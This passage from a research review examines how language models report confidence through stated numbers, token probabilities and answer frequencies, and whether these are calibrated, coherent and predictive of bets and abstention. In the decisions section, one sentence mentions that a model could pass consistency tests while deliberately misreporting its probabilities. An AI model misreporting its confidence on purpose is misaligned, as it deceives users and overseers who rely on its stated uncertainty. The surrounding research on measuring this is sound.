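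The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8 for a right answer and (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3 for a wrong one. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the share of right answers.

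Many questions are so easy or so hard that all 50 results are the same, and 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. CalibSFT therefore uses equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that training covers the whole range. It trains the model to write the target number after every response, but to imitate the reasoning only when the response is correct.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones. The original model had already been post-trained, so this isn't a comparison with a base model.

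| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, general | ECE, general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

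Rewarding only right answers left the stated probabilities about as overconfident as before, even though accuracy in mathematics rose. The two calibration methods, CalibSFT and RLCR, worked best together. CalibSFT alone lowered ECE on the general benchmarks but made the ranking of answers slightly worse, and adding RLCR improved both. The training questions were all mathematical, which may be why the remaining error was about twice as large on the general benchmarks.

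Better-calibrated stated probabilities don't necessarily agree with the other channels. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all 50 attempts, CalibSFT trains it to state a probability of 0, although the answer's frequency is 1. The training brings stated probabilities closer to the chance of being right, so it brings them closer to answer frequencies only where those frequencies are also calibrated.

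### Agreement between the channels

Zhang and colleagues also compared how well stated confidence agrees with token probabilities in base and instruction-tuned models. The first row gives the average for each combination of model, task and prompt.

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation across averages | 0.261 | −0.005 |
| Mean correlation across items | 0.118 | 0.172 |
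| Distance between the two channels | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The tuned models' stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated. But whether post-training also weakened the relationship between the channels depends on which correlation one uses.

The correlation across averages can disappear because the values are crowded together. Tuned models often had token probabilities close to 1 and stated scores close to the top of the scale, so their averages differed little from one combination to the next. Suppose the average stated confidence equals the average token probability plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the average token probabilities also have a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation is 0.05 / √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.71. If their standard deviation is only 0.005, the correlation falls to 0.005 / √(0.005² + 0.05²) = 0.10.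 The link between the channels is the same in both cases, but in the second the noise is ten times as large as the variation in token probability.

The correlation across items depends on variation within each task, so it doesn't have to fall when the correlation across task averages does. Suppose a tuned model has average token probabilities of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 on three tasks and average stated confidences of 0.93, 0.94 and 0.92. The correlation across these averages is −0.5, although they differ by no more than 0.02 on either channel. Within each task, the model may still state a lower number for the few items where its token probability drops. The correlation across items would then be high, however close the averages are.

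The correlation across items can also weaken when values cluster around a few numbers, and Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in both base and tuned models. Smaller base models mostly stated 8 or 10, while larger tuned models often had token probabilities so close to 1 that they hardly varied. The correlation rose with size among base models but stayed level or fell among tuned models. An average over all sizes can hide this difference.

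The rise from 0.118 to 0.172 is also too uncertain to show that post-training improved agreement (p = 0.054). The prompts may have contributed to the difference, because the base models saw two worked examples with confidence scores, while the tuned models got their instructions in a system prompt. On the two tasks with free-form answers, the tuned models' stated confidence usually followed semantic entropy more closely than the base models' did. These results are good evidence that post-training inflates stated confidence, but not that it weakens the link between stated confidence and token probabilities across individual answers.

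## Testing which channel is more coherent

Researchers can test coherence by asking a model logically linked questions and checking whether its probabilities fit together, without needing to know the right answers. In the most direct comparison, one model's stated probabilities were more coherent than its token probabilities. But some features of these tests can make a channel look more coherent than it is. For example, answer frequencies add up to 1 within a question, but they can still conflict across questions.

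### Linked questions and sure losses

Li and colleagues built their test from 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, of which exactly one applies. For 100 of the texts, the labels describe how a premise relates to a hypothesis: entailment (the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true), contradiction (definitely false) and neutral (neither). The other 60 are passages from medical research, with the labels affirmative, negative and inconclusive. For each label, the researchers asked in separate calls whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

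Let *s* be the probability of "yes" to the first question, *n* to the second and *d* to the third. If all the answers come from one coherent set of probabilities, then

*s* + *n* = 1, *s* + *d* = 1 and *n* = *d*

and the values of *s* for the three labels add up to 1.

In the classical argument for such rules, each probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". At these average prices, a bettor can buy both tickets for 0.53. One of the two statements must be true, so the pair pays 1 and the bettor gains 0.47. If the prices added up to more than 1, the bettor would profit by selling both tickets. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed profit a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly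 when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

The argument shows that the numbers can't all be fair prices. Whether a model needs coherent numbers to have credences is a separate question.

### Two channels on the same 480 pairs

Li and colleagues compared the two channels on 480 statements about labels, each paired with its negation. They read the token probabilities from the first token of a one-word reply and collected the stated probabilities with a second prompt. The model did not reason before answering.

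| Measure | Token probabilities | Stated probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs whose sum was more than 0.1 from 1 | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "No" more likely for both statements | 196 pairs | 10 pairs |
| "Yes" more likely for both statements | 4 pairs | 47 pairs |

The token probabilities of a statement and its negation usually summed to less than 1, while the stated probabilities summed to slightly more than 1. At least part of the incoherence therefore comes from the method used to get probabilities from the model.

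Random variation between runs can't explain the token result, since it would produce an average distance of only about 0.006. Confusion over double negatives such as "not contradiction" can't explain it either. When Li and colleagues left out the two labels that create them, the distance for token probabilities rose to 0.385.

The model seems to have leaned towards "no" in general. Since exactly one of three labels applies, coherent probabilities must average 1/3 for the single labels and 2/3 for their negations. The token probabilities averaged 0.24 and 0.50. They averaged only 0.43 for questions that should also average 2/3 but do not contain the word "not", such as "is the label either neutral or contradiction?" The stated probabilities were much closer, averaging 0.34 for single labels and 0.71 for negations. Most of their error was scatter from one pair to the next.

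The request for stated probabilities may have made them more coherent, because it asked for the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the same reply, so the model had to consider both answers before finishing. The one-word prompt did not require this. The comparison therefore changed the prompt as well as the channel, and it covered only one model.

### How a channel can look more coherent than it is

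#### Probabilities near 0 or 1

If a model gives 0.99 to a claim and 0.03 to its negation, the two sum to only 0.02 more than 1. But the first answer implies a 1% chance that the claim is false, and the second implies 3%, three times as much. A channel that often gives probabilities near 0 or 1 can therefore look coherent even when its answers imply probabilities for the same outcome that differ by a large factor.

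One remedy is to compare two systems only on statements to which they give similar probabilities. Another is to measure the error in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. Li and colleagues used both to compare Qwen's token probabilities with the probabilities from Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. They used neither to compare Qwen's token probabilities with its stated ones, so some of the stated channel's advantage could come from Qwen's tendency to state extreme numbers.

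#### Options that must add up to 1

Experimenters usually rescale the token probabilities of multiple-choice options to add up to 1, so a sum of 1 is not evidence of coherence. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen about the three labels one at a time, its token probabilities added up to 0.71 on average.

Rescaling those three probabilities to add up to 1 reduces their difference from the multiple-choice answers, from 0.131 to 0.085 per label, but does not eliminate it. A stated distribution has a similar problem if the prompt requires the numbers to add up to 1.

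#### Coarse stated values

In Li and colleagues' test, 0.05 and 0.95 made up 70.1% of the stated probabilities. These two values add up to 1, so small inconsistencies disappear, but a mistake about which statement is true can cause a large error. Suppose a model states 0.95 and 0.05 for 88 pairs of statements and 0.95 twice for another 12. Its sums are correct for the 88 pairs and too high by 0.9 for the other 12. The average error is 0.108, the same as for a model whose sum is off by 0.108 every time.

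The choice of measure can decide which system looks better. Jev's sums differed from 1 by more than 0.1 in 19.0% of pairs, compared with 11.9% for Qwen's stated probabilities. But Jev's average distance from 1 was 0.064, about half of Qwen's 0.122, because Qwen's errors, though rarer, were larger.

Coarse values can also make a model look less coherent. Freedman and Toni paired each claim with a more specific version and a more general one, and asked seven older models for the probability of each. On average, the models gave the specific version a lower probability than the original claim 58% of the time, and the general version a higher one 72% of the time. They counted equal probabilities as failures, although these violate no axiom and are common when a model states only a few different values.

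#### Wording

Some of the error may come from sensitivity to wording rather than a failure of logic. "Not entailment" and "either neutral or contradiction" describe the same event, but Qwen's token probabilities for such pairs differed by 0.106 on average. That is about a third of the 0.293 error for negation, so wording could explain part of that error but probably not all of it.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) includes a paraphrase test for stated probabilities. Imel and Qi studied simulated agents that see their own previous probability for a claim and their neighbours' probabilities, then state a new one. To test coherence, they replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability *p* in the prompt with 1 − *p*. The two answers should add up to 1, but Qwen3-4B's added up to 1.18 on average over 2,304 such prompts. In a controlled test of three small models,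 reversing the claim caused an error two to ten times as large as the change from a paraphrase with the same meaning.

#### Completing a sentence

The probability a model gives to the next word of a sentence is not the probability that the sentence is true, so a model isn't incoherent if these probabilities don't sum to 1 for a statement and its negation. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the small model SmolLM2-135M. The model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 as the next word when the text denied that a computer was an airplane, and 0.00003 when the text affirmed it. The denial sensibly got the higher probability, but the two sum to nearly 0 because most of the probability went to other words.

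Richardson and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for the number of plausible next words before testing them. Pretrained models still did poorly on tests of negation, mutual exclusivity and consistency, and larger models satisfied some of the constraints less often than smaller ones. These results depend on the adjustment as well as the models.

A model could also pass all of Li and colleagues' checks by assigning 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to its negation, regardless of the text.

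### Answer frequencies across questions

If 70 of 100 samples answer "yes" and 30 answer "no", the frequencies are 0.70 and 0.30, which must add up to 1. But when the model is asked the opposite question, the frequency of "yes" need not be 0.30.

Li and colleagues measured token probabilities but did not count samples. One-word samples at temperature 1 would have about the same frequencies as these probabilities, so the sum of the frequencies for a statement and its negation would also differ from 1 by about 0.29 on average.

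Lower temperatures would increase this error. With greedy decoding, every frequency is either 0 or 1, so a pair's sum is correct when the two answers differ and off by 1 when they are the same. The model favoured the same answer to both questions in 200 of the 480 pairs, so the average error would rise to about 0.42. Reasoning before the answer could change all these frequencies.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested all three channels on one 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. They tested the model's confidence in its own answers, not in statements and their negations. They sampled 16 replies to each question at a temperature of 0.5, then measured how often each answer appeared, the probability the model stated for it, and P(True).

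One test on factual questions added up the model's confidence in all the different answers it had given to the same question. The total differed from 1 by an average of 5.06 for stated probabilities and 4.13 for P(True). A model can produce such totals by giving six different answers and rating each of them almost certain. The sampled frequencies added up to 1 by construction.

Matta and colleagues also used two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of Fight Club born?", which requires knowing who the director was and where that person was born. By the product rule, the probability of getting both steps right equals the probability of getting the first right times the probability of getting the second right given the first. The two sides of this equation differed by 0.257 for frequencies, 0.268 for P(True) and 0.060 for stated probabilities. But the stated probabilities were nearly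 all close to 1, and 1 × 1 = 1, so they could satisfy the rule without carrying much information.

In another test, the researchers told the model the answer to the first step and asked only the second. They reasoned that confidence in the full question should never be higher than confidence in this easier one. When confidence was measured by frequency, it was higher for the full question in 31.0% of cases.

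However, a coherent model can fail both of the two-step tests. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to Martin Scorsese having directed Fight Club and nearly 1 to Scorsese having been born in New York. Asked where the film's director was born, it answers "New York" with a confidence of 0.95. When the second prompt names David Fincher as the director, the model answers "Denver" with a confidence of 0.60, because it is less certain of his birthplace. This drop in confidence is reasonable, since the second prompt corrected a mistake. The product rule would also seem to fail, since the model gave Fincher a probability of at most 0.05, and 0.05 × 0.60 is only 0.03, far below 0.95.

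Chance also causes some violations. With 16 samples, two frequencies that estimate the same probability will often differ, and about half of those differences will count as violations. The 31.0% therefore probably overstates how often the frequencies are incoherent. A cleaner test would sample answers to a statement and its negation, with no new information in either prompt.

### Related questions asked together

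Stated probabilities are much more coherent when the model is asked related questions in the same conversation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three models on 30 sets of questions about future events. Some sets contained an event and its opposite, some two descriptions of the same event, and some a series of thresholds, such as for how far a share price would fall. They asked each question in a new conversation, then asked the questions in each set one after another in the same conversation.

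When the questions were asked in separate conversations, more than half of the sets contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. Within one conversation, violations fell to 10% of the sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single set for Gemma 4 31B. A model that can see its earlier answer of 35% can subtract it from 100%, so consistent answers within one conversation don't show that the model would give consistent answers to users who ask separately.

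Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation, so a sum of 1.05 counted as much as a sum of 1.23. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so some violations may reflect random variation between replies. At least one of the violations they list is actually coherent. Qwen2.5-32B gave a 70% chance that courts would block certain restrictions on postal voting and a 60% chance that courts would strike down the restrictions. Courts can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so the first probability can be higher.

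Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, also measured the size of the violations. They showed models a share's daily returns over 60 days and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. They then asked separately about each of the 14 events that one can build from these ranges, excluding the impossible and the certain event. Their measure of incoherence is the largest guaranteed profit per ticket that a bettor could make at the model's stated prices.

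In one case, the model stated 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for either of the two. If these were the prices of betting tickets, a bettor could buy the first two for 0.7833 and sell the third for 0.8167. The payouts always cancel out, so the bettor keeps 0.0334, or about 0.011 per ticket.

Across 15 models, the average profit over 100 forecasts varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

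With GPT-OSS-120B, asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the profit almost to zero. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced it, but asking about two events without such a close logical link raised it. Adding questions therefore seems to help only when their answers constrain each other.

#### Other changes to the prompt

Andrews and Sarkar also found that irrelevant remarks could make GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts roughly ten times as incoherent. One of the most harmful was a note saying that the user's "gut" put the probability at around 70%. If such a note pulls the model towards 70% for both an event and its opposite, the two probabilities sum to more than 1. A remark about having had coffee that morning also had a significant effect. But GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, so even ten times its usual profit is only about 0.02, a tenth of Mistral's.

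Adding useful information to the prompt had mixed effects on coherence. Forecasts became more coherent when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range. They became less coherent when the model had to count those returns itself and use the proportions as a starting point, or when the prompt included a news headline about the company. The coherence score for stated probabilities can therefore change with the prompt, even when the events stay the same.

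### Averaging, weighting and reversing the question

Averaging up to five replies reduced the profit against GPT-OSS-120B only modestly, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five. This suggests that its incoherence did not come mostly from random variation, which averaging would have removed.

Averages can also look coherent when the individual replies are not. Imel and Qi give the example of a model that states 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability for both a claim and its opposite. Both averages are 0.5, so they add up to 1. But a user who asks each question once gets a single pair of replies, which adds up to 0.4 a quarter of the time and to 1.6 another quarter, so the average error for single pairs is 0.3.

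Even when Freedman and Toni averaged five replies to each question, the probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to a total more than 0.10 away from 1 in 72% of cases across their seven models. Asking the models to think step by step barely changed this figure (73%). These results may not apply to later models. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1. The model still made some errors with combined claims, such as judging two claims together more probable than one of them alone.

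Freedman and Toni also tested what they call "logit sampling" on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Despite its name, this is the token-weighted average of stated numbers described earlier. It gives a refined stated probability, so comparing it with ordinary stated numbers does not compare two channels.

| GPT-4o, 100 sets of claims | Average of five stated numbers | Weighted by token probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
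| Specific claim gets a lower probability | 66% | 76% |
| General claim gets a higher probability | 74% | 83% |
| Sum with negation more than 0.10 from 1 | 59% | 58% |
| Sum with negation more than 0.15 from 1 | 46% | 52% |

Weighting improved the order of the claims but not the sums, as one would expect of a method that mostly breaks ties.

A more direct repair is to ask for the probability of a claim and of its opposite, then average the first answer with 1 minus the second. If the answers are 0.70 and 0.48, the repaired probability of the claim is (0.70 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.61, and that of its opposite is 0.39. The repaired probabilities always add up to 1, so passing this check is no longer evidence about the model. They may not be more accurate either. When Imel and Qi used the repaired numbers throughout a simulation, the final Brier score was better than with either original wording for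 only one of three models.

### Coherence after new evidence

A model's probabilities should also follow Bayes' theorem when it sees new evidence. For two competing claims, the odds after the evidence should equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one claim divided by its probability under the other.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether the token probabilities of base models change as Bayes' theorem requires. For example, they measured how a speaker's stated taste for social observers changed the model's odds that the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. They compared this change with the likelihood ratio computed from the model's own probabilities.

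Larger models' changes correlated more closely with what Bayes' theorem required, but every model changed its odds too little. In the largest, with almost 15 billion parameters, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 16 would typically have multiplied them by only about 4. The correlation can't detect this shortfall, since a model that always moved its log-odds by half the right amount would still have a correlation of 1. These models were updating on how people write, so the test may be a poor guide to how a post-trained model would revise a probability it states.

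Filbry and colleagues tested newer, post-trained models in two tasks, and reasoning helped in both. In a game of 20 Questions, the models' probabilities for possible animals followed Bayes' theorem much more closely with reasoning. But the researchers read token probabilities when the models did not reason and asked for stated probabilities when the models did, so the comparison changed both the channel and the use of reasoning.

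The other task, identifying made-up proteins from measurements, used stated probabilities throughout. In one case, Gemma 4 31B gave the most likely protein a probability of 0.643 without reasoning, when the correct value was 0.967. With reasoning, it worked through the calculation and stated the correct value. The change of channel therefore can't explain all of the improvement, though it may have contributed to the result in 20 Questions.

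## Comparing each channel with the model's decisions

A model's probabilities can be coherent and still have no effect on what it does. If a probability guides the model's actions, it should predict which bets the model accepts and which questions it declines to answer. Researchers can test a channel this way whether or not they accept some philosophers' view that belief is whatever best predicts behaviour.

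### How payoffs set a threshold

Suppose a bet gains 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. If the event has a probability of *p*, the average gain from taking the bet is

2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. A model that states 0.40 should take the bet, and one that states 0.20 should decline it. More generally, a bet that gains *r* points or loses 1 is worth taking above a probability of 1/(*r* + 1). The same threshold applies to screening a patient for a disease, if missing a sick patient costs *r* times as much as screening a healthy one.

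A test can also let the model choose whether to answer a question or abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores 0, answering raises the expected score when the probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.50 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

These thresholds assume that the model chooses the option with the highest average score. A model that states 0.40 and declines the first bet may not be using its stated probability, or it may be avoiding risk. Researchers can estimate the model's threshold from its choices instead, or use a test that works for any threshold.

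### One hidden number behind 16 outputs

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, estimated the thresholds using 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a particular player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and whether one condition of a social science experiment would have a higher average outcome than the other.

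Nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, gave 16 outputs for each case. Three outputs reported a probability as a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were decisions between two options, such as whether to screen the patient. The models made one decision without guidance. For the other 12, they were given thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%, each stated in three forms: a minimum probability, a ratio of how much worse one error is than the other, and a bet.

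Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which each case has one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, that influences all 16 outputs. For decisions, the formula is

log-odds of choosing "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

with separate values of *a* and *b* for each decision prompt, and *b* always positive. The fitted threshold is the value of *z* at which the model chooses "yes" half the time. For example, if *a* is 2.08 and *b* is 3, the threshold is 1/3. The model then chooses "yes" 89% of the time when *z* is 0.5 and 11% of the time when *z* is 0.2.

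To test the formula, the researchers inferred *z* for new cases from the three probability reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions alone and predicted the reports. They measured success by concordance, which extends AUROC to outputs with more than two values. Concordance was between 0.80 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weaker ones. For the most capable models, predictions stayed accurate even for domains and forms of decision left out of the fitting. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

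#### What the stated number captures

For the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of outputs. Smolin and Wilder measured this by predicting each output twice, once from the stated probability and once from all the other outputs, and comparing how far each concordance was above the chance level of 0.5. For instance, if the other outputs gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.88, the stated probability would recover 0.38 / 0.40 = 95%. For weak models, the stated probability recovered much less, and the full set was also less predictive.

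This is good evidence that strong models' stated numbers put cases in much the same order as their decisions do. It is weaker evidence on whether the numbers are the right size, because the statistical model assumes that *z* equals the stated number on average. Suppose a model states 0.40 for patients but makes decisions as if their probability of disease were 0.20. Their *z* will be about 0.40, and the model will seem to need too high a probability before it acts. A model that stated accurate numbers and really did need too high a probability would produce the same result.

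GPT-5.6 Terra's fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three forms. Weaker models' thresholds were further off and varied with the form, and these models often required a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Risk aversion could explain that difference, but inflated stated numbers can't, since the same numbers apply to all three forms.

Smolin and Wilder did not test token probabilities as an alternative predictor, although seven of their nine models have open weights. Their result shows that a strong model's stated probability predicts its decisions well, but not that it predicts them better than the other two channels do.

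### Variation between reasoning samples

The prompts in this study asked the model to reason first, so the stated number and the decisions for a case followed different reasoning. To measure how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. Each model then continued from each of its pieces five times, stating a probability each time. Typically, about half of the variance in stated probabilities within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

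Averaging therefore works better when each stated number has its own reasoning. If half of the variance comes from the reasoning, averaging five numbers removes 80% of the variance when each has separate reasoning, but only 40% when they all share the same reasoning. Some of the other half may also come from reasoning, since the model was again told to reason first when asked for a number.

In a second experiment, the two models gave all 16 outputs after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. Reports and decisions generally predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning. This helps answer the objection to the main result that stated numbers might predict decisions only because both depend on obvious facts such as the patient's age. Those facts were the same across all 20 pieces of reasoning for a case, so the stated number must also reflect something that changes from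 one sample to the next.

### Token probabilities and abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compared how well token probabilities and stated confidence predict whether a model abstains. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, then answered them again with a fifth option to abstain. The token probability of the first answer, rescaled with a temperature, predicted abstention much better than question difficulty. Stated confidence added predictive information in all four models, even though it was worse than token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This fits Kumaran's later finding that stated confidence predicts commitment better than correctness.

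GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its rescaled token probability was 0.77. The prompt included no payoffs to set this threshold, only a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and advice to be cautious. The abstention rate fell gradually as the probability rose, and on the fitted curve it was still about a third at a probability of 0.90.

These decisions reflected only a little of the information in the token probabilities. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so if the model had answered only the questions where they were highest, its accuracy would probably have been above 90%.

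The researchers also tested whether confidence causes abstention by shifting Gemma's internal activations towards low or high confidence. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the low extreme to 7.0% at the high extreme. However, they found the direction of the shift by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred answering over abstaining with questions where it preferred answering only weakly. The direction may therefore represent both confidence and a tendency to abstain.

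### Decisions that use unreported information

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a test that works for any threshold and any attitude to risk. Suppose a model states 0.30 for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom have the disease, and it diagnoses the disease in 20 of the 100. If its decisions depend only on the stated probability, about 6 of those 20 patients should have the disease. If 15 of them do, the decisions must use information that the stated probability leaves out.

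The study tested only stated probabilities, in GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models gave a probability in one call and, in another, decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The four medical tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test, but most of the failures were small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 15.2% for Llama, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek R1 and 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The intervals for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning included zero.

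Random error in the stated number is enough to make a model fail the test, so failing doesn't show that the model has a better probability that it doesn't report. Suppose a model's estimate is 0.5 for one patient and 0.1 for another, but chance variation makes it state 0.3 for both. It will diagnose the first patient more often, and that patient is also more likely to be ill, so the decision carries information that the stated number doesn't. Because Yamin and colleagues used separate calls, differences in reasoning between them could easily have caused such errors.

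Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check with *z* in place of the stated number. In highly capable models, decisions added little information about the truth once *z* was known. This suggests that combining many outputs removes much of the error in a single report. However, the check was easier to pass because they had inferred *z* partly from the decisions.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether choices shifted consistently in one direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and clearly did not in only one, Llama on the fever task. A model could pass both tests and still be misreporting its probabilities on purpose, because the tests only check whether some rational agent with those probabilities could have made the same choices.

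### Bets against the model's own probabilities

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found much larger mismatches. The researchers used 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models. For each question, they collected a stated probability and a token probability, then gave the model $100 to bet at the market's odds. When the market's probability is 0.45, for example, a model should bet on "yes" if its own probability is higher and on "no" if it is lower.

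Whichever channel the researchers used, no model bet on the side favoured by its own probability more than 79% of the time. For the GPT models, the rate was often below half. Most of the models could work out a good bet when the probability was obvious. On a fair coin with misleading odds, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, and only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side.

The token probabilities were not a fair test of this, because the prompt asked the model to predict "T" or "F", and nearly all the token probability can go to the more likely outcome. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet "no" when the market's probability is 80%. But its token probability for "T" can be above 80%, and the bet on "no" would then count as inconsistent.

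The stated probabilities avoid this problem, so the mismatch between them and the bets is more informative. But the betting prompt asked the model for a new estimate, this time showing it the market's probability. If the model only moved its first estimate part of the way towards the market's, it would still bet on the same side. A new estimate could fall on the other side, especially if the first was close to the market's. The sample betting prompt also included an example of a bet on "yes" but none on "no", while the coin test showed both. Random variation is unlikely to be the main cause, because the models mostly chose the same sides when Pal and colleagues changed the rule for valuing money.

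#### Answer frequencies and challenges from users

Pal and colleagues also tested answer frequencies, but against a different kind of decision, whether the model kept its answer when they questioned it. A model that acts on its confidence should keep an answer more often when it gives that answer in most of its samples. With 100 samples per question, the rank correlation between answer frequency and how often the model kept its answer, averaged over four datasets, was between 0.57 and 0.68 for the three open models. The average correlation for the token probability that the answer was true varied more between models, from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.76 for Gemma 2 9B.

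They sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and then correlated the group averages. Correlations between averages can be much higher than those between individual answers, which is also a limitation of Ni and colleagues' comparison of stated and token probabilities.

### Penalties that barely affect abstention

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models abstain more when the penalty for a wrong answer is higher. Their test, RiskEval, includes the scoring rule in the prompt, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. Ten models either answered and stated their confidence or abstained. The models gave their confidence in the same reply as the answer, so differences in reasoning between calls can't explain a mismatch.

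Neither abstention nor stated confidence changed much with the penalty. The table shows average results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, across penalties of 10 or more. The score is the average number of points divided by (1 + penalty).

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Actual score | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
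| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 40.3% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 25.6% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 14.8% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 0.761 | 11.9% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

GPT-5-mini's average confidence of 0.670 was far below the 0.91 needed to justify answering at a penalty of 10, but it kept answering. Following its stated confidence would have avoided most of its losses. For all ten models, abstaining from every question would have scored 0, which is better than following stated confidence would have done. Their stated confidence was useful but much too high for these questions.

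The prompt may have contributed, because it told the models to provide their best answer right after explaining the scoring. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference, but the prompt still asked for a best answer. Wording had a large effect in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Told to abstain below a certain confidence, Gemma 3 27B almost never did so unless the threshold was at least 80%, and even then it abstained only about a third of the time. With 13 of 20 rewordings, the model abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

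Training can also make models respond to penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise found that leading models almost ignored penalties in the prompt. After reinforcement learning that gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, models' willingness to answer depended on the λ used in training. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model that had to adapt to different ones.

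### Whether capability explains the difference

Capability probably explains part of the difference between these results. Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models made more predictable decisions, and their strongest model was newer than any in the other three studies. Yamin and colleagues found the largest failures in Llama 4 Scout, although extra reasoning improved GPT-5's result only slightly.

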